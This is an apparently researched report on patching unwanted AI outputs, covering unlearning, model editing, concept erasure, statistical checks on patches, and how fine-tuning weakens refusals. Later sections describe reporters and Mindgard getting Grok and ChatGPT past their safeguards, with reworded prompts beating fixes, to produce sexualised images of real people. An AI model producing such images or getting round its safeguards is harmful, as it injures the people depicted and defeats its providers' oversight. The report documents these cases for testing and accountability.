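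The researchers' main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in the model's answers as part of a matching run of five or more words. They collected matches from 100 answers per passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. When they fine-tuned the three models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, coverage of books by other authors averaged 48.5%. For some books it reached 85–90%, with single runs of more than 460 words.

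Llama-3.1-405B shows the effect of safety training most directly, because its developer published the weights from before and after it. Coverage was as high as 92.0% before safety training, and between 10.5% and 24.5% in the later version, which was trained to follow instructions. After fine-tuning on Murakami's writing, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the coverage figures. Researchers in this field usually require a match of about 37 words before they call a passage memorised, since a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily occur by chance. The summaries also supplied the model with names, events and some of the original wording, from which it could rebuild short phrases. Cooper says the researchers who reported the figures should have repeated the procedure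 with books published after the models' training, to find out how much of the coverage came from chance and from the summaries.

Liu and colleagues' own figures support part of this criticism. In the Murakami experiments, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues also compared answers about one book with the text of an unrelated book and found 11.1% coverage. But the prompts for those answers didn't summarise the unrelated book, so the comparison can't show how much the right summary helps.

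With GPT-4o, however, runs of 50 or more words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and a summary can't supply that much exact text. Cooper accepts these long passages as evidence of memorisation. The percentages are still a poor measure of how much of each book the models contain, but safety training clearly left long passages in the weights.

### Editing a stored fact

Model editing is meant to change a single fact in a model without retraining it on a large collection of text. The best-known method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). ROME treats one matrix in the model, W, as a memory. When the model processes a name, earlier layers produce a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying k by W gives the value, Wk, which carries facts about the named person or thing to later layers.

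To find the right layer, engineers garble the name so that the model loses the fact, then restore the original internal numbers one place at a time until the answer returns. Next they calculate a value v* that would make the model give the new answer, and change the matrix so that the old key produces it. In simplified form,

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The full method also uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce side effects. It can't avoid them completely, because the edit changes the value for every other key m in proportion to m's overlap with k, kᵀm / kᵀk. If the overlap is 0.1, the value for m shifts by a tenth of the full change. The shifts from 1,000 unrelated edits of the same size and overlap would partly cancel out, but would still typically add up to about 0.1 × √1,000, or three times the full change.

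This may help explain the damage that Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli describe in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). As they edited one fact after another, the model slowly lost earlier edits and general skills, then collapsed abruptly. A provider with thousands of complaints could not simply make a separate edit for each.

A harmful answer is rarely a single fact, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues adapted knowledge editing in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024). Their method compares a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and finds the layer where the model's internal numbers differ most between the two. It then adjusts that layer's weights in a few training steps, using one example. They report that this made the responsible weights somewhat less toxic, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mainly kept them from becoming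 active. This is a step towards removal, but it doesn't prove that the model would be slow to relearn the behaviour.

Editing is best suited to a wrong fact that the model gives consistently, such as the false date of birth in noyb's complaint. The accusation against the town councillor may not come from a stored fact. If the chatbot invents a different crime in each conversation, engineers have no single value to replace.

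### Erasing a concept from an image model

Concept erasure changes an image model's weights so that it no longer generates a certain person, character or type of object. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods in *Unstable Unlearning* and found that erased concepts can return after harmless fine-tuning.

The methods work in different ways. ESD fine-tunes the model until a prompt with the unwanted concept has the same effect as no prompt at all. Unified concept editing (UCE) calculates new weights directly, in the layers where the prompt's words influence the picture. It chooses the matrix W that minimises

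Σ_erase ‖Wc − W₀c′‖² + Σ_keep ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, c is the numerical form of a concept, and c′ is the numerical form of a general substitute. The first sum makes a celebrity's name act like "a person", and the second preserves the effect of other words. A third method, MACE, combines direct calculation with fine-tuning.

In one experiment, the researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased violence, hate, harassment and self-harm. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased celebrity or judged the image unsafe:

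| Method | Celebrities: after erasure | Celebrities: after fine-tuning | Unsafe images: after erasure | Unsafe images: after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | – | – |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 40.3% | 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

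UCE was almost perfect for celebrities, which shows that removed content does not always return in practice. But in the other experiment it left 64.9% of the images unsafe from the start, so its stability there is little evidence of successful removal. An edit can redirect the particular words tied to a name, but violence can appear in a picture without any obvious word in the prompt.

A small amount of further training can bring erased content back. After the erasure method MACE had removed ten celebrities from a model, some returned after only 20 training steps on 250 images. Erased objects could also appear without being requested. In one case, a user who asked for an aeroplane would have got a car, which the researchers had erased.

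Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Fine-tuning moves the weights in certain directions, and if these overlap at all with the directions that represent the erased concept, some of the concept returns. The team tested older models in laboratory conditions, so the rates may differ in current products. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also found that erasure methods typically suppress a concept and leave its representation largely intact. In that study, though, the researchers fine-tuned the models on pictures of the erased concept itself, which makes it easier to bring back.

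### Why complete removal might not be enough

Even perfect unlearning would not always stop a model from generating the content again. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that if a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt, a capable model can reason with them as if they had been in its training data. It may also be able to work out forbidden content from permitted knowledge left in the model. They conclude that providers would still need filters.

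Users can bring removed content back by supplying the missing information in the prompt, and how serious this is depends on how much they have to supply. Someone who wants a chatbot to recite a novel would have to paste in the novel, so the model would add nothing. In chemistry, a few missing details might be enough, because the model can still draw on the rest of the subject. Removal is therefore more useful for exact text and isolated facts than for content that follows from general knowledge. A search tool makes the problem worse because it can add the removed material to the prompt even when the user doesn't have it.

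Bogen and colleagues argue more broadly that removing data and preventing outputs are different aims, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. An image model trained without any official picture of a cartoon character may still produce a close likeness if it learned from fan art and descriptions. In the councillor's case, there may be nothing to remove. If no document accused her and the chatbot made the story up, deleting every text about her would not address the cause and might leave the model with fewer true facts about her.

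Reliable suppression may satisfy an injunction against repeating a statement, but it would not address the Munich court's finding about memorised lyrics.

### Filtering the training data beforehand

A developer can avoid having to remove content by never training on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data for new models. Training the knowledge into these models later was much harder than training it into models whose safeguards were added after training. Unlike an unlearned model, they had no hidden knowledge to revive, so an attacker had to teach them the subject from the beginning. They could still use such material when it was in the prompt, as Shumailov and colleagues' argument predicts.

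A provider that receives a report today could filter the material out of the next model's training data, but the deployed model would keep it until the replacement was ready. Filtering also works only if the developer can find the material, and a song may appear on thousands of websites with small differences.

### Downloadable weights and hosted services

Removal matters most when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can leave out the company's filters, compress the model or train it further. As *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* notes, even harmless fine-tuning can undo the unlearning, so a user may restore dangerous content without meaning to. The company can't recall or repair the copies, so it has to make its safeguards durable before release.

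In a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users can't change them or bypass the filters around them, so for most flagged outputs, removing the content has little practical advantage over reliably blocking it. The provider can also add another patch if the first one fails. It still has to check that compressing or updating the model doesn't bring the content back.

Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Liu and colleagues used such services to recover long passages from GPT-4o and Gemini. But Google's output filter still worked on the fine-tuned Gemini and often returned an empty answer when the model began to recite a book. A provider can therefore let customers change a model and still control what leaves its servers, as long as the filter also covers the fine-tuned versions.

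## How can anyone check that a patch works, and does it last?

After a provider blocks a flagged output or tries to remove it, someone has to confirm that the model has stopped producing it. The obvious test is to send the relevant prompts many times and count how often the output reappears. If it never does, the repeat rate is probably low, but even a low rate could mean thousands of repeats on a popular service. A patch that passes the test may also stop working after the next change to the model.

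### What a clean test shows

Suppose engineers have patched the chatbot that falsely accused the town councillor of bribery. They collect 2,000 answers to questions about her, and none contains the accusation. If the patched model still made it with probability p, the chance of getting n clean answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

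(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works well for samples of more than about 30. For 2,000 clean answers, the 95% upper limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, ten million questions about the councillor would produce 15,000 repeats. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. The engineers would need 300,000 clean answers to bring the limit down to one in 100,000.

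A clean test is stronger evidence that a patch works if the model failed often before. If the old version made the accusation in 2% of answers, 2,000 clean answers from the patched version are strong evidence that the patch reduced the rate at least thirteenfold. But if the old rate was one in 10,000, the unpatched model would have had an 82% chance of giving 2,000 clean answers too. Engineers therefore need to test the old version as well, to measure how often it failed.

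The rule also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble real use. If the engineers got the 2,000 answers by trying 100 wordings 20 times each, up to 3% of all wordings might still produce the accusation every time, even if they drew the 100 at random from users' questions.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting a finding of no harm. The same question applies to tests of a patched chatbot, because repeats of the flagged content go uncounted if the person or program checking the answers doesn't recognise them.

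### Estimating a rare failure

The effect of a successful patch is hard to measure because the failures become too rare to count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, propose reversing the change that fine-tuning made until the failure is common, measuring its rate there, and using that measurement to estimate the rate in the patched model.

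The main example is a version of the model Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing two secret passwords or keys. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time this takes to run can reveal information about the secret. In each set of 2,000 attempts, both the original and the fine-tuned model usually produced no failures. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to count enough failures to show that fine-tuning had helped.

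To amplify the failure, the software runs both versions and combines their probabilities for each possible next token u:

log p_α(u) = log p_old(u) + α · [log p_old(u) − log p_new(u)] − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the new model, and setting it to 0 gives the old one. Positive values go past the old model, away from the new one. Suppose the model must choose between a safe and a faulty token, and the patch has reduced the probability of the faulty one from 1% to 0.1%. Setting α to 1 raises the faulty token's probability to about 9%, and setting it to 2 raises it to about 51%.

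The researchers then find a value of α at which failures are common but their rate has not yet begun to level off toward 100%. They do this by measuring how far the combined probabilities have moved from the old model's, which doesn't require anyone to judge answers at this stage. In the password example, they chose 4.5 and generated 1,024 answers at that setting, of which 124, or about 12%, were failures.

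The last step is to estimate the failure rate P at another setting β, such as −1 for the patched model:

P(β) = P(α*) · exp[(β − α*) · s]

Here α* is the chosen setting, and s is the slope, which measures how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. To estimate s, the software calculates how much more likely each failed answer would become if α increased slightly, and averages the results. If the slope were 1.5, the patched model's failure rate would be 0.12 · exp(−5.5 · 1.5), or about one in 32,000. If the slope were 1.7, the rate would be only a third as high, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated failure rate.

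Of the 41 estimates the researchers compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 and needed up to about 1,000 labelled answers and a larger number of unlabelled ones. If an estimate of one in 30,000 were this accurate, ten million requests would produce between about 110 and 1,000 repeats, a much narrower range than "up to 15,000".

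One of the four larger errors was an estimate about eight times too low, which could make a patch look much safer than it is. The comparison includes only failures common enough to count directly, so it can't show how accurate the method is for rarer ones. All the tests used one fairly small model and short pieces of code, so results for long answers about a person could be worse. The method measures how often chosen prompts cause the failure, but it can't find new wordings that cause it.

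Both versions of the model must use the same tokens, and the tester needs their full lists of token probabilities. The provider has these, and so does anyone who downloads both versions of an open model. A regulator of a closed model usually doesn't, so it would have to order the provider to run the test or give inspectors access.

### Why the same test gives different scores

Common failures are easier to count than rare ones, but their measured rates can still change for trivial reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless questions and answers. They then tested each model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, and counted how many it fulfilled.

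The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices during training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A provider that trained a patch once and saw a similar improvement could not tell whether the patch or the seed caused it.

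Scores also varied when the researchers tested exactly the same model five times, and they varied more after fine-tuning. In one case, a fine-tuned Llama model refused to write an insult about Asian students, then wrote a xenophobic one in response to the same prompt. A provider should therefore repeat the training with several seeds to show that its method works, and test the released version repeatedly to show that this version works.

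Test results can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software chooses less likely tokens. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, where the software always chooses the most likely token, but the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing every setting available to users, because a patch that works at zero may fail at a higher temperature.

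The choice of test can make an even larger difference. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical text and tested it with two sets of harmful requests. The model refused 79.5% of those in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench.

General safety tests can also miss a specific failure, so a good score is weak evidence that a patch for that failure still works. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assess loan applications, its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But when given loan prompts designed to provoke discrimination, it cited protected characteristics, such as sex or religion, in 95.8% of its answers, up from 66.7% before fine-tuning.

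### Errors by the automated judge

Tests can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so testers use a classifier or another language model to judge them. The judge for SORRY-Bench had an agreement score of 0.81 with human labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. That is accurate enough to compare models with very different failure rates, but not to measure a rare failure without human checks.

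Some errors come from a poor definition of failure. In a test by Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use against a relative. The model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as fulfilling the request. Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic test of code. In all 13 failures across two of their direct counts, the model had used the safe command but had not handled one type of error message. These were real faults, but not the security hole the test was supposed to detect.

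False alarms become a serious problem when real failures are rare. Suppose a patched chatbot repeats the accusation once in 10,000 answers, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers. In 10,000 answers, the judge will flag about ten harmless ones and at most one real repeat. People therefore have to read every flagged answer before the provider can report a failure rate.

Missed repeats are harder to find because nobody looks at the answers the judge has passed. Testers can estimate how many it misses by mixing in answers they know contain the accusation. If the judge catches only 80% of these, the upper limit after n clean results rises to about 3/(0.8 · n). For 2,000 answers, the limit is 0.19% instead of 0.15%. The known repeats should include unusual wordings, or the judge will seem more reliable than it is.

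### How later training weakens earlier repairs

A test result applies only to the version tested. Providers keep training their models to add skills or correct other failures, and some let customers train them further. Even training on harmless data can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests.

Seth and colleagues measured this effect in four models with between three and eight billion parameters. They trained a low-rank adapter for each model with one pass over harmless data, then averaged its refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows the change in percentage points:

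| Model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes after training on maths may be due to chance. The largest falls are far greater than the differences Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. Training on code hardly affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama model's refusals, so a provider can't predict the damage from the subject of the data alone.

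The damage can also grow with more training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after five passes over the data and to 45.0% after 20. Training on maths problems raised it to only 14.5% after 20 passes.

A provider can't prevent this loss of safety just by removing harmful training examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the harmless examples responsible for the damage usually pass such filters. The new content seems to matter more than the training itself. A Llama model lost much less of its safety when Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers to the training questions than when they used answers written by people.

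These studies measured the loss of general refusal training, not of a patch for a single flagged output, which might be more or less durable. The closest evidence is the experiment by Arif and colleagues, in which later training against gender bias partly undid a patch for toxic language.

### Which defences slow the loss

Providers can protect earlier safety training while they train a model for something else. Zhang and colleagues compared four existing methods on the same database task, with these attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

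| Protection during training | After 5 passes | After 10 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 20.0% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Alternating between safety examples and task data | 14.8% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| Adding safety examples with a hidden trigger | 12.6% | 18.5% | 28.9% |
| Restricting changes to the first tokens of an answer | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

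All four methods slowed the loss, but none stopped it. Zhang and colleagues' own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, did better. At each training step, it compares the weight changes that would improve the task with those that would strengthen a refusal. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task update. For a single safety direction s of length 1 and a task update g, this means

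g′ = g − (g · s) s, whenever g · s < 0

For example, suppose an update has two numbers. The first affects only performance on the task, and the second affects only safety, with a positive second number making the model safer. An update of (3, −1) would improve performance but weaken safety, so the method changes it to (3, 0). The full method protects several directions at once.

After five passes on the database task, this method reduced Llama's attack success rate to zero, and the model's task score was 98.0% instead of 98.3%. The attack success rate stayed close to zero in longer runs. In a separate comparison, the method increased training time from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU-hours.

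These results come from the method's developers, and they may partly reflect more frequent refusals in general. Mistral-7B's attack success rate fell from 23.6% before any of this training to 4.2% after training on database queries with the method, so the model became more cautious than it was originally. The developers measured usefulness with task scores and general knowledge tests, which wouldn't reveal over-refusal. Seth and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about whether safety and other abilities occupy directions separate enough for this kind of protection.

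The safety example in these experiments was again a general refusal. Protecting the councillor's patch would require one of its own examples, such as a question about her with a truthful answer. Zhang and colleagues found that an example about one type of harm protected well against that type, but they didn't test corrections of false statements.

A provider can also repair a model after training has weakened it. One quick method adds part of the difference between the weights of a safer reference model and those of the original:

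θ_repaired = θ + α · (θ_safe − θ_original)

Seth and colleagues tried this on a Llama model whose refusal rate on HarmBench had fallen from 87.0% to 57.5% after training on medical consultations. With α set to 0.2, the repair took about three seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. A separate run at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and severely damaged the model's medical knowledge. They leave open whether such repairs survive repeated fine-tuning.

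Further harmless training doesn't reliably undo the damage either. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behaviour gave a description of a picture that scored 95 for misalignment. After training on harmless data, its answer scored 55 but was still judgmental and stereotyped. One example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

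### Keeping old failures as permanent tests

No defence guarantees that a patch will last, so providers need to retest it with every update. In a regression test, each past failure becomes a permanent test case. In the councillor's case, the provider would store the reported prompt, the conversation before it, the system instructions, the generation settings and a definition of what counts as a repeat. It would also add reworded prompts and similar harmless questions. Before each release, software would run all the stored cases on both the current and proposed versions.

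The provider must decide in advance how many repeats should stop a release. Suppose it has 1,000 past failures and collects 300 answers for each, or 300,000 in total. If each failure still occurs in 0.1% of answers, the provider will see about 300 repeats, so stopping for any repeat would block every release. It could instead stop a release only when a single case produces four or more repeats. At the same 0.1% rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one update in four. If the accusation against the councillor returned to its old rate of 2%, the rule would stop the release about 85% of the time.

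A low average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a single case. If all 300,000 answers were clean, the rule of three would put the average failure rate below one in 100,000. But each case has only 300 answers, so the failure rate in any one case could still be as high as 1%. The provider should therefore collect more answers for the cases where failure would do the most harm.

To test the patch, the provider should keep some of the stored prompts out of training and regularly add new ones.

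The provider should rerun the tests not only after changing the weights but also after changing the system instructions, adjusting a filter threshold or compressing the model, because these can also bring a failure back. A completely new model won't include a patch made to the old model's weights, so the provider needs to keep the corrective training examples as well as the test cases. The software that Seth and colleagues describe releases a repaired version only if it meets set safety thresholds, and keeps earlier versions so the provider can go back to one. These thresholds protect a particular patch only if the tests behind them include that patch's test cases.

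### What a credible verification report would contain

A credible report would give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. With invented results, the report on the councillor's case might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of a repeat | Any false statement that the councillor committed a crime, in any language |
| System tested | Version, date, system instructions, filters, temperature and access to web search |
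| Exact reported prompt | 60 repeats in 3,000 answers before the patch and none after it; upper limit 0.1% |
| Unseen variants | 3,000 new wordings with one answer each; two repeats, upper limit 0.21% |
| Harmless neighbours | 1,000 similar questions; 12 wrongly refused, compared with nine before the patch |
| Judge | Caught 294 of 300 known repeats; people checked every answer it flagged |
| Repeated training | Results from five seeds, if the provider claims that the method works in general |
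| Retests | The same figures after each update, including failed tests |

Someone outside the team that wrote the training examples should write the unseen variants, and the harmless questions should be as close to the reported prompt as those in PatchBench. The provider can publish the reported prompt if this does no further harm, but an independent tester should keep some variants secret so that nobody can train the model on them.

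An outsider can carry out much of this test by sending prompts to the public service, as journalists have done with Grok. This tests the filters and the model together, but the provider's own safeguards can interfere. While Fraser and colleagues were testing OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the company flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark. They couldn't resolve this before their deadline, so they left those questions out. A regulator would need an agreement that lets it send prohibited requests without losing access and still get the same answers as any other user.

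## How have companies' fixes held up in public?

Journalists and security researchers have retested several products after the companies announced fixes. They usually make few attempts, can't see what the company changed and have no measurement from before the fix, so their results are less precise than those of a laboratory experiment. But they test the service people use, with all its filters on, and the company doesn't choose the prompts.

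### Grok and photos of real people

Grok answers users publicly on the social network X and privately in its own app and website. Its maker, xAI, launched an image generator called Grok Imagine in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), in late December the public account apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women and children.

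At the peak in early January 2026, Grok generated thousands of sexualised images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. These image counts show how large the failure was, but not how often Grok refused a request.

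By mid-January, X had announced a fix. It blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X and added restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", without naming those places. The British media regulator, Ofcom, called this a welcome development, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, and on 26 January it announced an investigation into X.

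Nine reporters from the news agency Reuters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, said that the person had not consented, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The agency published the results on 3 February in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The full text also appeared as NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, which gives these figures:

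| Dates of the test | Attempts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test can't show whether Grok would have refused those requests.

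Only seven of the 24 failed attempts ended with a message describing the request as inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no answer, showed a general error message or produced a picture of somebody else, and the reporters couldn't always find out why. Some of the apparent blocks may therefore have been malfunctions.

The fix reduced the flood of images from Grok's public account, but users could still get them from the private chatbot, much as ChatGPT's block on personal names did not cover OpenAI's services for developers. The fix probably still reduced the harm, because the public account had been posting the images where anyone could see them, while an image from a private chat spreads only if the user shares it.

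The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Companies could therefore already block requests this plain in January 2026, so the limits of the technology can't explain Grok's results.

### Did Grok improve between the two rounds?

Grok's success rate for these requests fell by 14 percentage points in two weeks. Reuters could not determine whether a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness was responsible, and xAI did not answer questions about what it had changed. A standard calculation shows how much of the difference could be due to chance. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured with n₁ and n₂ attempts,

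z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the success rate for both rounds together, 74 out of 98, or 75.5%. The numerator is 0.144 and the denominator is 0.088, so z is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. If nothing about Grok had changed, a difference this large in either direction would appear in about one in ten such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from a rise of three points to a fall of 32.

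Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes that the attempts were independent. The same nine people made them, and some were follow-ups in conversations where Grok had already complied. If, for example, the attempts came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance would double and z would fall to about 1.2. The second round may also have contained a different mix of requests.

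The reporters would have needed about 140 independent attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%. A patch that worked well would have been much easier to detect, since reducing the success rate to 10% would have meant about four images in the second round instead of 29. The test was therefore too small to show whether Grok was improving, but it did show that the private chatbot still had a serious problem two weeks after the announcement.

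Some later accounts understate the time between the rounds. Malwarebytes, a security company, says the second round took place five days after the first, but Reuters counts the five days from its reporters' first request for comment. The rounds were at least 11 days apart, so xAI had more than five days to improve its safeguards.

Nobody ran the same prompts before the restrictions, so we can't calculate how much the fix reduced the private chatbot's failure rate. The rate may have fallen from close to 100%, or it may not have changed.

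### Later checks on Grok

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website. Some of this material became unavailable after the magazine asked about it, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). WIRED's finding is harder to interpret than the Reuters test because it doesn't include the number of attempts, and a picture still online may be old. It does show that xAI had not found and removed everything.

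InternetUA also reports preliminary findings by Canada's privacy commissioner that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the beginning. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked. Expecting evidence from the company, which alone has records of all requests, is stricter than accepting a fix until somebody proves that it has failed.

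There are also signs of improvement. In September, PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk* reported on checks by the *New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. By then X had placed tighter limits on Grok, but it still could not control the child sexual abuse material that users posted themselves. A provider can make some progress with its model while its platform still carries a lot of similar content from other sources.

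### What regulators had decided by December 2026

Ofcom had still not decided its case against X in October. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* says that the regulator had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it must issue a provisional view and let the company respond before making a final decision.

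The investigation covers how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X handled those reports. It doesn't cover image creation in the separate Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. A decision against X would therefore not settle whether the patch to Grok's image generator worked.

Ofcom nevertheless negotiated changes to that service with the company, now called SpaceXAI. In January the company introduced restrictions to stop people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. Reuters obtained such images later that month but did not break down its results by country, so the restrictions may have worked better in Britain than elsewhere. The company later blocked pornographic images for users with British internet addresses and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit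 conversations with British users.

A block based on a user's location doesn't stop the model from generating the same picture for someone in another country. The block may be enough to comply with British law, but it does little to protect a British woman if a user abroad uploads her photo.

The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December, the week the EU's ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. She asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. By then, the Commission had fined three companies under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. One was X, fined €120 million in an older case. The Commission tells critics of its pace that its decisions must also stand up in court.

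American authorities had acted sooner, but mostly by letter. California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent, and 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it planned to prevent non-consensual sexualised images. Eleven months after the scandal, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had ruled on whether X's response was good enough. Like the Chinese cases, this one gives providers little guidance on how many repeats an authority will tolerate.

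### ChatGPT's violent and sexual images

In May 2026, Mindgard, a British security company, told OpenAI that a prompt could make ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures of invented adults. Some showed nudity or sexual posing, and others showed injured or captive women. Mindgard received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that users could easily get around the block.

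The BBC covered the case in an article that Graphic Online and Capital FM also carried as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Capital FM dates it to 18 June, between two and a half and seven weeks after the first report. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard tried again and reported that the prompt, with further small changes, still produced disturbing content.

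OpenAI's description suggests that the fix was incomplete because it targeted a type of prompt. The BBC understood that further measures would discourage the model from producing images in response to such prompts, but this kind of safeguard may miss variants, as the experiments on neighbouring prompts showed. OpenAI says it also checks finished images, but in these cases the checks evidently let some through.

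In an earlier case, Mindgard found a way to obtain nude pictures of real people, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The researchers then reported that a different approach still worked, and they showed the BBC a new picture they had made with it. OpenAI's fix may have stopped the original prompt from working, but it did not prevent other content of the same kind.

Mindgard makes money by finding ways around safeguards so that AI companies can fix the weaknesses, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that safeguards are weak. BBC journalists saw some of the pictures, so this interest is not a reason to dismiss the finding. It still matters because Mindgard did not say how many attempts it made, so readers can't tell whether it succeeded once in five tries or once in 5,000.

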